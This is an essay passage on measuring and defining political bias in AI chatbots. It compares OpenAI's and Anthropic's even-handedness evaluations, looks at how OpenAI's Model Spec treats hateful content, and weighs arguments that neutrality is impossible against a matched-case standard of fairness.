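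OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Two older models had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale where 1 is very biased. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show political bias. That figure is low partly because people rarely ask about politics, and it would still allow up to 100,000 biased answers per billion.

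Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's test doesn't match the company's talk of objectivity. The criticism has some force, because the test's five categories mostly concern how a model talks about politics, not whether its claims are accurate. OpenAI also grades the answers with its own model, GPT-5. Running that grader on the 30-word answers from the Post's test would help show whether the two sets of results look so different because of the word limit or because the grader is lenient.

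Anthropic tests for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The two requests in a pair come from opposite political sides. For example, one asks the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. Anthropic then uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence.

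Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 only 66%. Using Anthropic's model as the judge could favour Claude, but GPT-5's verdicts matched the judge's 92% of the time. Human raters agreed in 85% of cases in a similar test.

Grok did well on Anthropic's test but mostly gave one-sided answers to the Post. The tests used different versions of Grok, but a single model could produce both results, because Anthropic's test mostly measures how well a model argues on request, while the Post's measures what it says when it isn't asked to argue a side. Neither company reports a separate score for loaded terms, and Anthropic acknowledges that an overly simple measure would miss "subtle bias in word choice".

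The two companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids hateful content about protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes", but allows depictions of hateful content for critical or educational purposes. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override this rule. But users can switch off a separate rule against abusing individuals. In the document's example, a short, balding professor asks for a roast. OpenAI separates attacks on a group's standing from ordinary rudeness, much as Waldron does.

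The rule on hateful content also covers discrimination that involves no insult. In one example, a user wants a roommate advertisement that says "No white people", and the model should write it without the exclusion. "No parents" is acceptable. OpenAI therefore treats an allocational harm, the loss of a room, as hateful content, which merges the two goals in a single rule. The examples also protect white people and Christians, so the written rule is more symmetrical than the classifier Rozado tested. But OpenAI still had to decide that parents were not a protected group, although US law bars most landlords from turning away families with children.

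In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two additions that affect which words the model uses. The model should use past conversations and other context to understand what a user wants, which could favour the user's own word. It should also follow relevant social norms, which could favour a different word. Norms for talking about immigration, for example, differ between a newsroom and a border patrol office.

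Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. An outsider can check more easily whether a model has broken a rule than whether it has shown good character. But a rule works only for the cases its author thought of, and no list will include every disputed name.

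OpenAI also wants to avoid making too many moral decisions for others. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to obey only instructions OpenAI considers good for society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The roommate examples show that it can't avoid moral judgments altogether.

### Neutrality and matched cases

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral but that developers should still try to come closer. They say that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject, that a moderate position is still a position, and that staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer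 are uncertain, and that models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's biases.

They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. A model can refuse to answer, which is clear but unhelpful. It can present every reasonable view, but then someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain credibility. Gemini's argument for conquest shows how that can happen. A model can also mirror each user's politics, which applies the rule of copying the user's word on a larger scale, but this may reinforce what people already believe.

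The reply that matters most for developers is that they don't need a neutral point. They only need to treat matched cases alike. Fisher and colleagues include a version of this standard, which they call uniform neutrality:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M(x | K) is the model's answer to question x when the user or setting has characteristics K, and L is a different set of characteristics. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get equally useful directions in a liberal state and a conservative one. Developers can also apply this idea by swapping one party for the other in the question itself, as Anthropic does with its pairs.

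This reply answers much of the argument that neutrality is impossible. It doesn't depend on any view about where the political centre lies, and researchers can check it without knowing anyone's intentions. Users mostly want a model to treat the main parties in their country fairly, and few want it to be neutral about tolerance itself. Democrats and Republicans agreed to a surprising extent about which models came closest to treating the parties fairly.

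Even so, someone has to decide which cases match, and Fisher and colleagues' experiment shows the difficulty. They expected models to give several views on political opinions but a direct answer on the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on these rights 68.8% of the time, which they counted as a departure from the ideal. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which many American conservatives would consider a matter of political opinion.

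A model can also pass a test of matched cases by insulting both parties equally, just as it can close a gap between groups by offending everyone. If the model has learned a false belief that both parties share, swapping the parties won't reveal it.

The standard is hardest to apply when the same words harm two groups unequally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses the sentence "Jews are parasites", from 1930s propaganda, as an example of dehumanising language. "Landlords are parasites" is also an insult, but it isn't associated with a genocide. Suppose a developer could score harm from 0 to 1 and wanted to block everything above 0.5, and that the sentence about Jews scored 0.8 and the one about landlords 0.3. A filter that treated equal harms alike would block only the sentence about Jews, while one that treated equal words alike would block both or neither. The developer has to choose which kind of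 equality matters more.

Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, is more concerned about harm to vulnerable populations than about neutrality. On that view, some of the differences Rozado found may be justified, but only if developers apply the same standard to every group. Calling Democrats dishonest does not seem more harmful than calling Republicans dishonest. The classifier also gave little protection to Mormons or poor people. Mormons would qualify for extra protection if the reason is a history of persecution, since Missouri's governor ordered the militia in 1838 to exterminate them or drive them out, and poor people would qualify if the reason is present hardship.

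A developer could therefore treat the same words alike by default and require a stated reason for any exception. That reason would have to apply equally to other groups in the same position. People would still disagree about the reasons, as they do about when a model should show difference awareness, but they could argue about them openly.

The same approach helps with names, though it doesn't determine which rule to use. A developer who says "undocumented immigrants" because the group prefers that term should also call opponents of abortion "pro-life", and one who insists on statutory terms should use them even when the law's wording pleases progressives. Descriptions without labels hold up best when the sides are swapped, because "people who want abortion to be illegal" is as plain as "people living in the country without legal permission". They would still disappoint activists on both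 sides who want the model to use their word.
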